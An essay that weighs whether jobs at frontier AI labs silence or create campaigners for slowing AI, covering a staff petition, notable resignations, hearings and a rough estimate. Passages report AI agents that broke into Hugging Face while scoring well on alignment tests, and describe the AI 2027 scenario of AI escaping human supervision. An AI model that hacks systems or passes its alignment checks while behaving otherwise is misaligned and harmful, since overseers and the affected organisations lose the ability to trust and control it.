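It is hard to say how many signers worked on safety. About 40 of the 867 people who gave their names on the first day list a job in safety, alignment or something close to it, including one who recruits for OpenAI's safety research. Forty would be about a tenth of the 373 full-time safety staff that Olson counted at four labs in March, but the real number must be higher because some signers, including the well-known Anthropic safety researchers Samuel Marks and Jan Leike, gave only their employer. Joe Carlsmith, Neel Nanda and the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October also signed.

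Google DeepMind's staff can sell their shares easily, yet they signed at the lowest rate. If money were the main thing keeping people quiet, one would expect the opposite. Roughly a third of Google's signers withheld their names, compared with just under a quarter of Anthropic's and about a sixth of OpenAI's.

Support from company leaders may matter more than money. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the petition. Google doesn't seem to have done so. But Anthropic also attracts people who were already worried about AI, and the request was so mild that it hardly threatened the value of anyone's shares.

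### What the signers wanted

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signers and that "they don't want a pause." He said they were worried about how the technology was advancing and wanted the option of slowing it later. But in September, Marks wrote that many staff at AI developers wanted to slow down, and that this "was the intent" of the petition.

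The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because someone can want a slower race without wanting development to stop. But they give different impressions of how satisfied the signers were with the current pace. Neither man had surveyed the signers, and Marks was one of them.

Seventy signers attached comments on the first day, and some went well beyond the petition. In 2025, Leo Gao of OpenAI had said only that he wished people could coordinate not to race. He now wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." David Clyde, who works on training OpenAI's models, wrote that he was afraid of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown in the near future, or even "an indefinite ban on AI development."

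A few were blunt about what their own employers were doing. Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, said that the industry is trying to build things smarter than people without knowing how to control them, and called this "an insane and suicidal thing to do."

Others were much less enthusiastic. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one governments improvised in a crisis. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, didn't want the US to slow down while its competitors kept going.

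None of the 70 commenters demanded an immediate halt, though Carroll came fairly close. People who comment probably feel more strongly than the average signer, so Wildeford was most likely right that few signers wanted a pause in July. Marks's account fits a minority of the signers better than the whole group.

### How much the employers shaped the request

Anthropic had already taken much the same position when some of its employees signed the petition in July. On June 4 it became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Futurism quotes the company as arguing that everyone would benefit from "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development."

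Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, and he had also talked to the White House about building the tools, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). In its endorsement, OpenAI said only that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it. The company did not commit to any specific action now.

Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed the petition clause by clause. He was glad it existed and thought it decent by the standards of 2024, but considered it "softpedaling." He would have preferred it to say that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control." He assumed that the companies' communications teams had fought hard over the wording. Thezvi also preferred Soares's sentence, but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signers and that the organizers were right to avoid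 it.

If thezvi is correct, the signers' own opinions, as well as their employers' interests, limited what the petition requested. Petition drafters have to choose between a stronger demand and more signatures, and this petition had to suit both Gao and people who opposed stopping. The companies backed it only after its launch, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. More than a thousand people had therefore signed without their employer's formal endorsement, although those who knew that their chief executive or chief scientist was signing would hardly have expected trouble.

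The petition is also addressed to the government, so it puts little pressure on the companies. One of thezvi's readers thought that employee letters work when they press management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return after the board fired him in 2023. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, disagreed, saying that politicians know they can't judge these questions themselves and that credible public statements make it politically safer for them to act. Anthropic later cited its employees' signatures in a post suggesting that it might do more to help pace AI, Fortune (2026) reported in September.

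I would not expect a lab to punish anyone for signing something its chief executive had signed.

Signing it shows that staff will publicly ask for restraint, but only a demand that their employers opposed would test whether staff will defy their employers.

### Letters that companies did not endorse

California's SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, was such a test in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against the models causing severe harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. That September, more than 100 current and former employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter urging Governor Gavin Newsom to approve the bill, but he vetoed it.

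Some of these people publicly contradicted their employer about a law that would have bound it. That took more independence than signing *Pacing the Frontier*, and far fewer people did it, even counting former staff. The companies' opposition explains only part of the difference, because the labs also had fewer employees in 2024 and their models had not yet hacked anyone.

Staff had been even more cautious that June. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* described human extinction as a possible result of losing control of AI, but its signers did not ask for a law or a slowdown. Nanda was the only current employee who signed it by name.

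Lab staff can organize against their own leaders' plans. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, hundreds of people at the rival companies Google and OpenAI jointly urged their employers to refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. No comparable group of current staff has told its own company to stop building more capable models. But a lab would give up much less by turning down some military work, and more of its employees may agree about surveillance than about extinction.

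The October 2025 statement calling for a conditional ban on superintelligence came closest to what halt advocates want. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates. Several signatories were current lab employees, but there seems to be no published count of them.

A missing signature is hard to interpret. Carlsmith and Nanda both signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but Carlsmith had hesitated over the terms of a ban and Nanda had rejected the idea, both for reasons that someone outside a lab could also give.

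### Hubinger and Marks

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that "Jacob is correct here." Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, Nolan reports. He later added that today's Claude models pose little risk and that he feared superintelligence emerging from AI that improves itself, according to NDTV.

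Marks, who stressed that he was not speaking for Anthropic, wrote that more senior people at AI developers tend to be more worried. He said that developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible rivals. He also wrote that developers can nudge a model toward better behavior but cannot reliably align it.

Both men spoke publicly, and Hubinger said his employer lacked a plan for the danger he feared most. A nondisparagement clause might well have covered that remark. There seem to be no reports that Anthropic punished either of them. That is encouraging, but both are senior, and dismissing them just after Coxon's resignation, with a stock market listing ahead, would have brought very bad publicity. A junior researcher, or someone at a more guarded company, couldn't safely assume the same treatment.

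Neither Marks nor Hubinger called for a halt in these posts. Marks reported that many staff wanted to slow down, and said he worked at Anthropic because he hoped his research would make extinction less likely. Hubinger said the danger was real but did not ask anyone to act on it.

Some outsiders found this combination appalling. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport wrote that the company's staff had described a weapon of mass destruction and then said they had no interest in stopping. That is unfair to Marks, who had described a widespread wish to slow down. But Newport's anger supports Soares's 2025 argument that warnings confuse outsiders when they come without a request to stop.

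Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose earlier silence about OpenAI troubled Ngo, said in September that he saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control very soon. He warned that "most people could die" in the same announcement in which he said he was joining the safety team at OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

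These warnings may still have helped people who campaign for a halt. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, says public support from current Anthropic staff was one thing that set Coxon's resignation apart from earlier ones. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell," and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. But Lichtenberg mainly credits the timing, because the public had already turned against data centers. It is therefore unclear how much Hubinger and Marks added.

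### Where current staff stop

The table below orders these statements by how much the people behind them asked for.

| Step | Example | Current lab staff involved | Position of the labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the risk | Hubinger's and Marks's posts, 2026 | Many, including chief executives | Several leaders say the same |
| Asking for regulation | SB 1047 letter, 2024 | Some of the 100 or more signers | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill |
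| Asking for the means to slow down | *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Nearly all of the 1,324 signers | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |
| Demanding a halt | Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Several | No frontier lab endorsed it |
| Organizing for a halt | PauseAI's protests | No well-known case | Not applicable |

Most current staff who speak about the pace of AI ask only for the means to slow it. Some signers of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted an actual slowdown, and several lab employees have backed a ban on superintelligence. The public record contains almost nothing beyond that.

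In 2023, the companies' leaders said even less in favor of slowing AI. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Time reported. But Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company who signed that year's letter calling for a pause, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. By 2026 Amodei was asking for the means to slow down, so lab employees can now comfortably say more in favor of slowing down than they could in 2023, and their employers are saying more too.

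A more drastic request isn't always riskier for the employee making it. An OpenAI researcher who supported SB 1047 in 2024 was asking for less than one who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but was defying the company. The number of signers seems to depend at least as much on what employers will tolerate as on how drastic the request is. This supports halt advocates' suspicion that employment narrows what people ask for, though employment doesn't stop them from speaking.

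Coxon's own statements fit that suspicion. He signed *Pacing the Frontier* while he worked at Anthropic. Six weeks later, as he left, he called for a coordinated slowdown and suggested that preventing a race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. He may have changed his mind, or he may already have wanted a ban in July, when he signed the strongest petition available.

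Outsiders also did much of the organizing for *Pacing the Frontier*. Notebookcheck reports that the nonprofits Guidelight and Encode AI ran it. Steven Adler, a co-founder of Guidelight, used to work at OpenAI. Current staff helped with the wording and presumably persuaded colleagues to sign. People can therefore do some organizing while working at a lab, though in this case it was for tools their employers also wanted.

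## What people do after they leave

A lab job permanently takes someone out of campaigning only if they stay quiet after leaving. The table below covers eleven of the best-known people who left a frontier lab between February 2024 and October 2026, sorted by where they went. It excludes people the companies fired, such as the three OpenAI safety researchers in October.

### Eleven departures

| Destination | Who left | On a safety team? | Stated reason | What came next | Position on a halt |
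|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another lab | Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Yes | Safety had lost out to "shiny products" | Alignment research at Anthropic | No known call for one; signed *Pacing the Frontier* |
| Independent research or evaluation | Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Related work (governance) | Had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly | Leads the AI Futures Project | Sympathetic to a pause that binds the biggest labs |
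| Independent research or evaluation | Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | No | Advertising in ChatGPT | Research fellowship at Harvard | None known |
| Independent research or evaluation | Joe Benton, Anthropic, August 2026 | Yes | Wanted outside checks on a dangerous race | METR | Would welcome holding progress at today's pace |
| Policy | Miles Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | Related work (advice on readiness for advanced AI) | Wanted independence and freedom to publish | Founded AVERI, which promotes outside audits of AI companies | No known call for one |
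| Campaigning | Steven Adler, OpenAI, November 2024 | Yes | Said later that the pace of AI terrified him | Newsletter; co-founded Guidelight | Wants the means to slow down |
| Campaigning | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | No | Labs were "gambling with our lives" | Interviews, events and testimony | Coordinated slowdown, perhaps with a temporary ban |
| Withdrawal | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Yes | "The world is in peril" | Planned to study poetry | None known |
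| Unclear | William Saunders, OpenAI, February 2024 | Yes | Thought OpenAI put products before safety | Testified to the US Senate | Asked for oversight and whistleblower protection |
| Unclear | Alex Turner, Google DeepMind, June 2026 | Yes | Google's deal with the Pentagon | Testified to New York City Council | None known |
| Unclear | David Robinson, OpenAI, by October 2026 | Related work (safety reports) | Called OpenAI's culture "broken" | Unclear | None known |

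One person joined another lab, three went into independent research or evaluation, one went into policy, two went into campaigning, and one withdrew from the subject. It is unclear where the other three went. Some of these classifications are debatable, since Brundage's institute could count as evaluation and Adler spends much of his time writing. No one in the table seems to have taken a job with PauseAI, ControlAI, MIRI or Stop AI. The two campaigners have asked for slower development, not a permanent stop.

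Six of the eleven had worked on safety teams, and only Adler among those six became a campaigner.

They also left for different reasons. Hitzig, an economist and poet, objected that advertising would exploit the private things people tell ChatGPT. Turner objected to a military contract. A person can resign from a lab on principle without wanting AI to go any slower, so not every such resignation frees someone who would campaign for a slowdown. Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had concerns closer to those of people who want AI development halted. Digital Market Reports wrote in October that OpenAI answered Robinson's criticism by saying it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

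The table includes only people who made news, which is its biggest flaw. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people at OpenAI who worked on the safety of very advanced AI had left. Only a handful of them explained why in public. If even a tenth of the 373 safety staff in Olson's count leave each year, that is about 37 people, most of whom presumably move quietly to another job. People who leave in order to speak out are much more likely to appear in the table, so the true share of leavers who campaign is probably well below two in eleven.

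### Coxon's warning

Coxon spent three years helping to make models more capable, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and gains most of its abilities. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) called him a former safety researcher, though he didn't describe his job that way. His case is therefore evidence about lab jobs in general, but only weak evidence about safety teams.

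He announced his resignation on X on September 8. The next day, Axios reported that the post had more than 115 million views. A day later, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reported more than 150 million. The Associated Press said that his posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). X counts views, and one person can view a post many times, so the number of people was probably much smaller.

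Coxon's resignation still drew an unusually large audience. Lichtenberg gives 6.1 million views for Leike's post in 2024 and about a million in the first 48 hours for Sharma's in February. Rank can't explain the difference, since Leike had jointly led a research team, whereas a former colleague called Coxon a "normal researcher," according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher* (2026). Lichtenberg mentions two possible explanations, public anger about data centers and the fact that a claim can seem truer just because people keep hearing it. Forlini points to the Hugging Face hack, which gave people a concrete picture of AI going wrong, and to how quickly Evan Hubinger backed Coxon from inside Anthropic.

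Politicians responded within days. "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency," one House Democrat told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down, according to Izaguirre (2026), in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*. Coxon may have hurried the companies' leaders into saying something they were already close to saying. Amodei had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and Nolan notes that OpenAI's chief scientist had endorsed slowing down in a blog post two days before Coxon resigned.

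Since then he has worked mainly as a speaker. He gave interviews on the day he posted and appeared on national television that Sunday. Axios reported that he would join a September 15 event for "pro-human" AI alongside Senator Bernie Sanders, who has been preparing a bill to pause AI development, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. On October 5 he testified in New York. Izaguirre calls him a leading voice for regulation. He doesn't seem to have founded an organization or joined an existing one.

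Several journalists thought Coxon had wasted his chance. Forlini complained that he named no dangerous project, no responsible executive and no law he wanted passed, and published no emails or screenshots. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle, because he had revealed nothing the public didn't know. Forlini's complaint about laws is slightly unfair, since Coxon did call for a coordinated slowdown and raised the possibility of a temporary ban. Forlini is right that he published no emails or screenshots, but confidentiality agreements cover such material, and California's law doesn't protect people who give it to reporters.

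Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher who thinks the fear of extinction is overblown, raised a different objection in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. He wrote that Coxon had feared AI long before either lab hired him, and was not an ordinary programmer who took fright at his own work. He also wrote that friends in effective altruism helped Coxon choose the timing and spread the message. The claim about Coxon's early fear has some support, since as a schoolboy he read *Superintelligence*, the book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that brought the idea of a rogue AI to a wide audience.

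This makes Coxon a better test of absorption, though Goertzel meant it as a debunking, because the charge is about people who were already worried when the labs hired them. If Goertzel is right, Coxon was one of them, and the labs kept him quiet for about three years before he joined their opponents. Nobody can say what he would have done otherwise. A 24-year-old mathematician without a lab job might have organized protests or gone to work at a bank.

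### Benton's move to METR

Joe Benton is a clearer case because he worked on a safety team. Hubinger was his manager. Benton left Anthropic at the end of August and had meant to explain why at some point, but Coxon's resignation made him want to do it sooner.

Benton wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He thought luck was part of the reason Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face hack. He said many of his former colleagues were terrified of what they were building but felt trapped, because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, and carrying on might mean taking part in something terrible.

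He thought that holding AI progress at its present speed could be a win, since the companies are trying to go much faster, and he didn't ask for a halt. He believed engineers could build the technical means to do this, but that political will was missing, as was legal protection from the antitrust suits companies could face if they agreed to restrain themselves together. He wrote that a company could lose control of its systems and the public might never know, and he was pessimistic about finding the political will while outsiders can't see what the most advanced models are doing.

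That is why he wants transparency first. He asked for companies to disclose how fast their models are improving and how close they are to building AI that improves itself. He also asked for stricter reporting of accidents and near misses, and for safety plans that meet a minimum standard, with independent assessors checking that companies follow them.

Someone who wants AI development halted could reasonably say that Benton is still not a campaigner. METR evaluates models and investigates incidents, and it depends on companies' cooperation for much of its access, so its staff have their own reason to be careful about calling for those companies to shut down. But campaigners quote testimony like his account of what people at Anthropic privately fear, and he could hardly have given it without having worked there. If the movement wins a slowdown, it will also need people who can tell whether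 companies are complying.

### Kokotajlo's later work

Kokotajlo left first of the three, so he has had the most time to act as a former insider. He had refused OpenAI's exit agreement, which allowed him to say why he left. In an online comment that spring, he agreed with campaigners who wanted a pause that would bind the leading labs, and he feared that weaker rules would spare those labs. He said disillusionment over this was part of why he left.

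He now runs the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that makes forecasts about AI. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which a fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own research until people can no longer supervise the systems. In one ending, the company keeps racing against China and the AI eventually kills humanity. In the other, it slows down, goes back to models whose reasoning people can follow, and keeps control. *AI 2027* states that the second ending is not a recommended plan, but the contrast clearly favors slowing down. In May, Vice President JD Vance said he had read it.

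Some of Kokotajlo's reputation predates his job at OpenAI. In 2021, before he joined the company, he published a forecast of the next five years of AI that many readers later thought had held up unusually well. He researched the future of AI both before and after his time there, so without the job he would most likely have done more forecasting. The movement to halt AI therefore probably didn't lose an organizer when OpenAI hired him. But his years at the company, and especially the way he left, brought his forecasts attention that a lifelong outsider's might not have received.

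### What a former insider can offer

On October 5 the New York City Council held a hearing of all 51 members to consider a package of AI bills. Its speaker, Julie Menin, had asked AI whistleblowers to testify (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, The Straits Times, 2026). Coxon came voluntarily, and Kokotajlo and Turner testified under subpoena. All three were there because they used to work at a lab. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that ten bills were under review, one of which would give whistleblowers a share of any fines.

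Turner knew things that an outsider could not have known. He tried and failed to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon, which he said contained no restrictions against "killer robots or mass spying." According to his testimony in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026), he sent 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures to Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, and Google signed while the executives were still evaluating them. This is one side's account, and the dispute was about military use rather than the pace of AI, but it is among the most specific public accounts of a safety researcher trying to change a lab from within.

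Coxon said that toward the end of his time at Anthropic he was trying to "automate" himself, that AI now writes most of the labs' code, and that people no longer check it very carefully. The companies also say that AI writes much of their code, but they are less likely to say publicly how carefully people check it.

Kokotajlo's testimony drew much less on inside knowledge, because he had left OpenAI two and a half years earlier. He said the agents that broke into Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores" on their alignment tests, and that OpenAI took days to find out what they had done. A well-read campaigner could have learned this from public disclosures. Knowledge of a lab goes out of date quickly, but the credential seems to last longer, since the council still wanted to hear this from a former OpenAI researcher.

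A person who gives up money to speak is also easier to believe. Forlini criticized nearly everything about Coxon's post but gave him credit for leaving before his Anthropic shares vested. Journalists have treated Kokotajlo's refusal to sign in much the same way. Shares probably keep some staff quiet, but they also make the few who give them up more convincing. PauseAI's volunteers have no such sacrifice to point to.

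Critics can still be influential without having worked at a frontier lab. Geoffrey Hinton's warnings are taken seriously mainly because of his science, and Bengio never worked at one. A lab job can also count against a critic. Goertzel's attack works only if readers care whether Coxon was frightened by what he saw or was already frightened when he arrived. People who took a lab job because they were worried about AI, the group halt advocates have in mind, can always be suspected of having learned nothing new there.

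Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified for the company at the same hearing. Izaguirre quotes him as welcoming "smart regulation" and saying that people must "work relentlessly" on the science of reducing the risks. Graham may believe all of this, but the hearing is still a very good illustration of halt advocates' complaint. The people who had left described companies out of control, while a safety researcher who had stayed represented one of those companies.

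### Rivals and organizers

Some people who leave over safety add to the competition by joining or founding other AI companies. Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic within weeks. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the same month and founded a company to build superintelligence. Coxon moved from one lab to another before he quit the industry. The largest example is Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI in 2021 and presented their new company as the more responsible one. It is now one of the two companies Coxon accused of racing. Someone who wants AI halted would consider the founders' departure worse than if they had stayed at OpenAI and said nothing.

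People who move to a rival sometimes still speak out. Leike sharply criticized OpenAI as he left and later signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an Anthropic employee. But his criticism was of the company he was leaving, and his new employer had good reason to welcome it.

People who leave the industry sometimes organize. Adler's Guidelight helped to run *Pacing the Frontier*, which would have been hard for an outsider who didn't know whom to call. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees, including Adler, Kokotajlo and Saunders, asked a federal court to consider their arguments against the company's plan to end its nonprofit's control. In both efforts, the signers relied on contacts from their jobs and on their claim to have learned there how the company makes decisions.

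However, neither effort asked for a halt or built anything that ordinary people can join. No one in the table seems to have set up a group that recruits members or holds protests. Perhaps that is to be expected, since they were researchers before they joined a lab and most still are, and training or testing models doesn't teach people how to organize. If this explanation is right, the labs didn't turn them away from organizing.

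### Bengio's appeal and the argument about quitting

Bengio published his appeal to lab employees on October 8, addressing it to researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that there are "real reasons to continue" and said he wasn't judging those who do. He asked them to consider honestly whether they wanted to join in an effort that might be pushing humanity toward catastrophe. He argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes gave way to the goal of making the next model easier to ship.

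The week before, Bengio had briefed the UN Security Council on the summer's AI incidents. Altman and Amodei spoke too, and by his account their speeches were very similar to his. All three said development had to slow down. He concluded that the companies' leaders were acting as though they had no choice, and he didn't expect governments to regulate in time.

If AI companies' chief executives are telling the Security Council that AI is going too fast, another researcher who resigns and says so adds less than Leike or Saunders did in 2024. A resignation can still deprive the company of someone's work and show that at least one person took the warning seriously enough to act on it.

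Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, his nonprofit. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and he told readers that it lacked time and "people like you." This recruiting is legitimate, and it addresses a practical worry for researchers who want to leave but need an income and computing power. But it also makes the best-known call to quit the labs partly a recruitment notice for another organization that builds AI.

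A 2026 debate on LessWrong began with some people's argument that safety researchers should quit because their work prevents "warning shots," accidents frightening enough to change public opinion but small enough to recover from. Fewer such accidents, the argument goes, will mean less support for a pause. The chief executive of MATS, the fellowship that trains many of the labs' recruits, replied that the next accident might kill people. He also argued that companies with weak safety teams would have accidents anyway, and that a pause would be of little use without trained researchers to work during it. He disclosed that much of what MATS had done might be counterproductive if the argument he was attacking was right.

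Several readers said that he had chosen a weak argument and not addressed the important ones. One had reorganized their life over the previous six months to advocate for a pause. They wanted a pause to give society time to decide what kind of future it wants, and objected to the idea that its purpose is safety research.

A member of OpenAI's alignment team, who admitted to being biased, said that as a rule of thumb, people should be very suspicious of any argument for making things worse now so that they can be better later, because those who try it usually only make things worse. The researcher wrote that safety researchers have many good options, without claiming that a lab was the best one, and that anyone who feels their work doesn't matter has a good reason to look elsewhere. The researcher also said that safety staff at OpenAI don't feel powerless and that people across the company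 had taken the recent incidents seriously, but didn't expect outsiders to take their word for it and hoped to show it through actions.

The rule is sensible, but it only covers people who would leave to let accidents happen, not those who leave to campaign or to work for an evaluator. One reply made the related point that declining to protect a company from the consequences of its own recklessness isn't the same as trying to cause harm.

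The more useful part of the debate was about safety researchers' leverage. One commenter thought they should threaten to leave now, because in three months to two years the companies would no longer need additional employees and the threat would be empty. Another suggested that they first coordinate and demand that their company work seriously toward an agreement to slow down, perhaps by going on strike. A few would stay whatever happened, so that someone could blow the whistle later. Coxon's remark about automating himself suggests that the first commenter's worry is plausible. If it is right, the hold that the labs and worried researchers have on each other will weaken over the next two years.

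Others doubted that leaving would hurt the companies much, since they could hire less scrupulous people to make their models look safe. People who defended staying replied that some of the most promising safety experiments cost tens of millions of dollars in computing power per attempt, which hardly anyone outside a lab can afford. One person proposed that researchers stop turning up for work. Another answered that the company would fire them after a month or two, which would have none of the social effect of a voluntary resignation like Kokotajlo's.

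Even in this debate, most of the alternative jobs people proposed were in research. The MATS chief executive listed METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research among the best places for most safety researchers to go, and another commenter cited Benton's move as an example of finding something better to do.

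## How many campaigners the labs may have cost or created

Safety teams may take potential organizers away from the movement to slow AI, but some people who leave those teams join the movement with credentials they would not otherwise have had. Nobody has counted either group. A simple estimate can still show which numbers determine whether the movement has gained or lost overall.

### A rough estimate

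Campaigners lost = N × p × s

Campaigners gained = E × q × m

N is the number of worried people the labs have hired, p is the share of them who would otherwise have campaigned, and s is the share of their campaigning that the job stops. E is the number of people who have left the labs, q is the share of them who then campaign, and m is how many ordinary campaigners one former insider is worth.

Suppose N is 300, somewhat below Olson's count of safety staff at four labs, and s is 0.9, since a few employees sign letters or speak candidly in public. Suppose also that 40 people have left, about a year's departures if a tenth of the staff leave annually, and that 15% of them campaign. The table shows the results for different values of p and m.

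| Would otherwise have campaigned (p) | Worth of one former insider (m) | Lost | Gained | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 13.5 | 6 | −7.5 |
| 5% | 3 | 13.5 | 18 | +4.5 |
| 10% | 3 | 27 | 18 | −9 |
| 30% | 3 | 81 | 18 | −63 |
| 30% | 15 | 81 | 90 | +9 |

If a former insider is worth three ordinary campaigners, the movement breaks even when p is about 6.7%. All the values are guesses, but the guesses for p and m matter more than the one for s. Halving s would only halve the loss, whereas p could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 30%, and m could be below 1 for one person and in the hundreds for another.

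The assumed 15% for q is probably too high, since it is close to the share among the eleven well-known leavers. If q is 5%, the gain falls from 18 to 6.

The formula also overstates the gain, because some of the leavers would have campaigned if they had never joined a lab. If p is 30%, that is true of 12 of the 40, and the gain falls from 18 to 6. If p is 5%, it is true of only two, and the gain is 16. But former insiders accumulate. If 40 people left every year and those who campaigned kept at it, the gain before this correction would be 54 after three years, while the loss would stay the same as long as the teams stayed the same size.

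The average value of m depends heavily on a few people. If five of six former insiders are each worth one ordinary campaigner and the sixth is worth 100, the average is 17.5 and the gain is 105, enough to outweigh even the loss of 81. Jacob Coxon was never on a safety team, and the audience for his resignation doesn't show that he is worth at least 100 campaigners, because people can read a post without joining a movement. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports that about two dozen people attended a rally outside a technology conference nine days after his post, though the Thursday morning timing probably reduced turnout.

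The formula leaves out two opposing effects. Holly Elmore believes that each hire also quiets friends and donors. If she is right and the movement loses just a twentieth of a campaigner this way for each of the 300, it loses another 15 in total, even if none of the 300 would have campaigned. But people who stay at the labs also give campaigners material, as Evan Hubinger did in September.

### How many would have campaigned

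Surveys of safety researchers' views can suggest an upper limit for p, since people seldom campaign for something they oppose. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reported that roughly two-thirds of about 125 alignment researchers supported pausing or slowing AI development. Nearly half of such supporters would have to become campaigners for p to be 30%, and about one in 13 for p to be 5%.

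The two-thirds figure is less reliable than it looks. Berg conceded to a reader that the question didn't distinguish between support for a full pause and support for a dramatic slowdown. Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all their respondents by posting on LessWrong, and offered to give $40 to an AI safety organization for each eligible reply. AI Safety Camp received $1,480 of the $3,720 in donations they list, which represents 37 respondents. One respondent had heard about the survey through the camp, wanted to help because its funding was in doubt, and wasn't sure they qualified as an alignment researcher. The same person checked the public data and found that about 55% of respondents who had published a paper supported a pause.

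The survey's respondents included at least one person each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, along with people from about 20 other organizations. Most probably worked outside the labs, so the survey is a reasonable guide to what a lab's recruits believe before they join, but a poor guide to what they believe afterward.

The Effective Altruism Forum poll that a reader quoted to Elmore is much weaker evidence. It drew 39 votes on a 21-point scale from subsidizing superintelligence everywhere to never building artificial general intelligence. The 13% who wanted no one ever to build it were five people. The organizer also asked which personal choices were acceptable. Somewhere between 67% and 74% of the 27 people who voted on that question thought it was fine to work at a lab in some capacity, and about half of that group accepted work on making models more capable.

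A companion poll of about 30 members of the rationalist community around LessWrong had similar results. According to *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, respondents leaned toward a global pause now or soon, strongly opposed never building artificial general intelligence, and mostly agreed that a safety job was acceptable even at one of the less safe labs.

These polls are tiny and were open to anyone. But if they are even roughly right, many people want a pause and see nothing wrong with working for the companies they want to pause, which infuriates halt advocates. The results also suggest that most people who want a pause don't feel they ought to campaign for one, so p could be far below the share who support a pause.

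Few of the people worried about AI campaigned before the labs had many safety jobs, which also suggests that those jobs have drawn few people away from campaigning. In 2022 McAleese counted only about 400 people in the field, and they mostly did research, wrote long blog posts and talked to policymakers. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes this as an "inside game", with advocates seeking influence through jobs in government and think tanks as well as at labs. MIRI's leaders, who did not work for a lab, treated public persuasion as a distraction for decades, Transformer reports. PauseAI began only in 2023. However, the public had little reason to listen to a campaign about AI before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so more people may be willing to campaign now than the past suggests.

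McAleese's 2025 count allows a crude estimate of p. Of the roughly 990 people he counted outside the labs, 79 (8%) worked for advocacy groups, including 35 (3.5%) at the three main groups calling for a halt. If lab staff would otherwise have taken jobs in the same proportions, p would be between 3.5% and 8%, close to the break-even point. Including volunteers would raise the figure, and so would more money for campaign groups, because it would let them hire more people.

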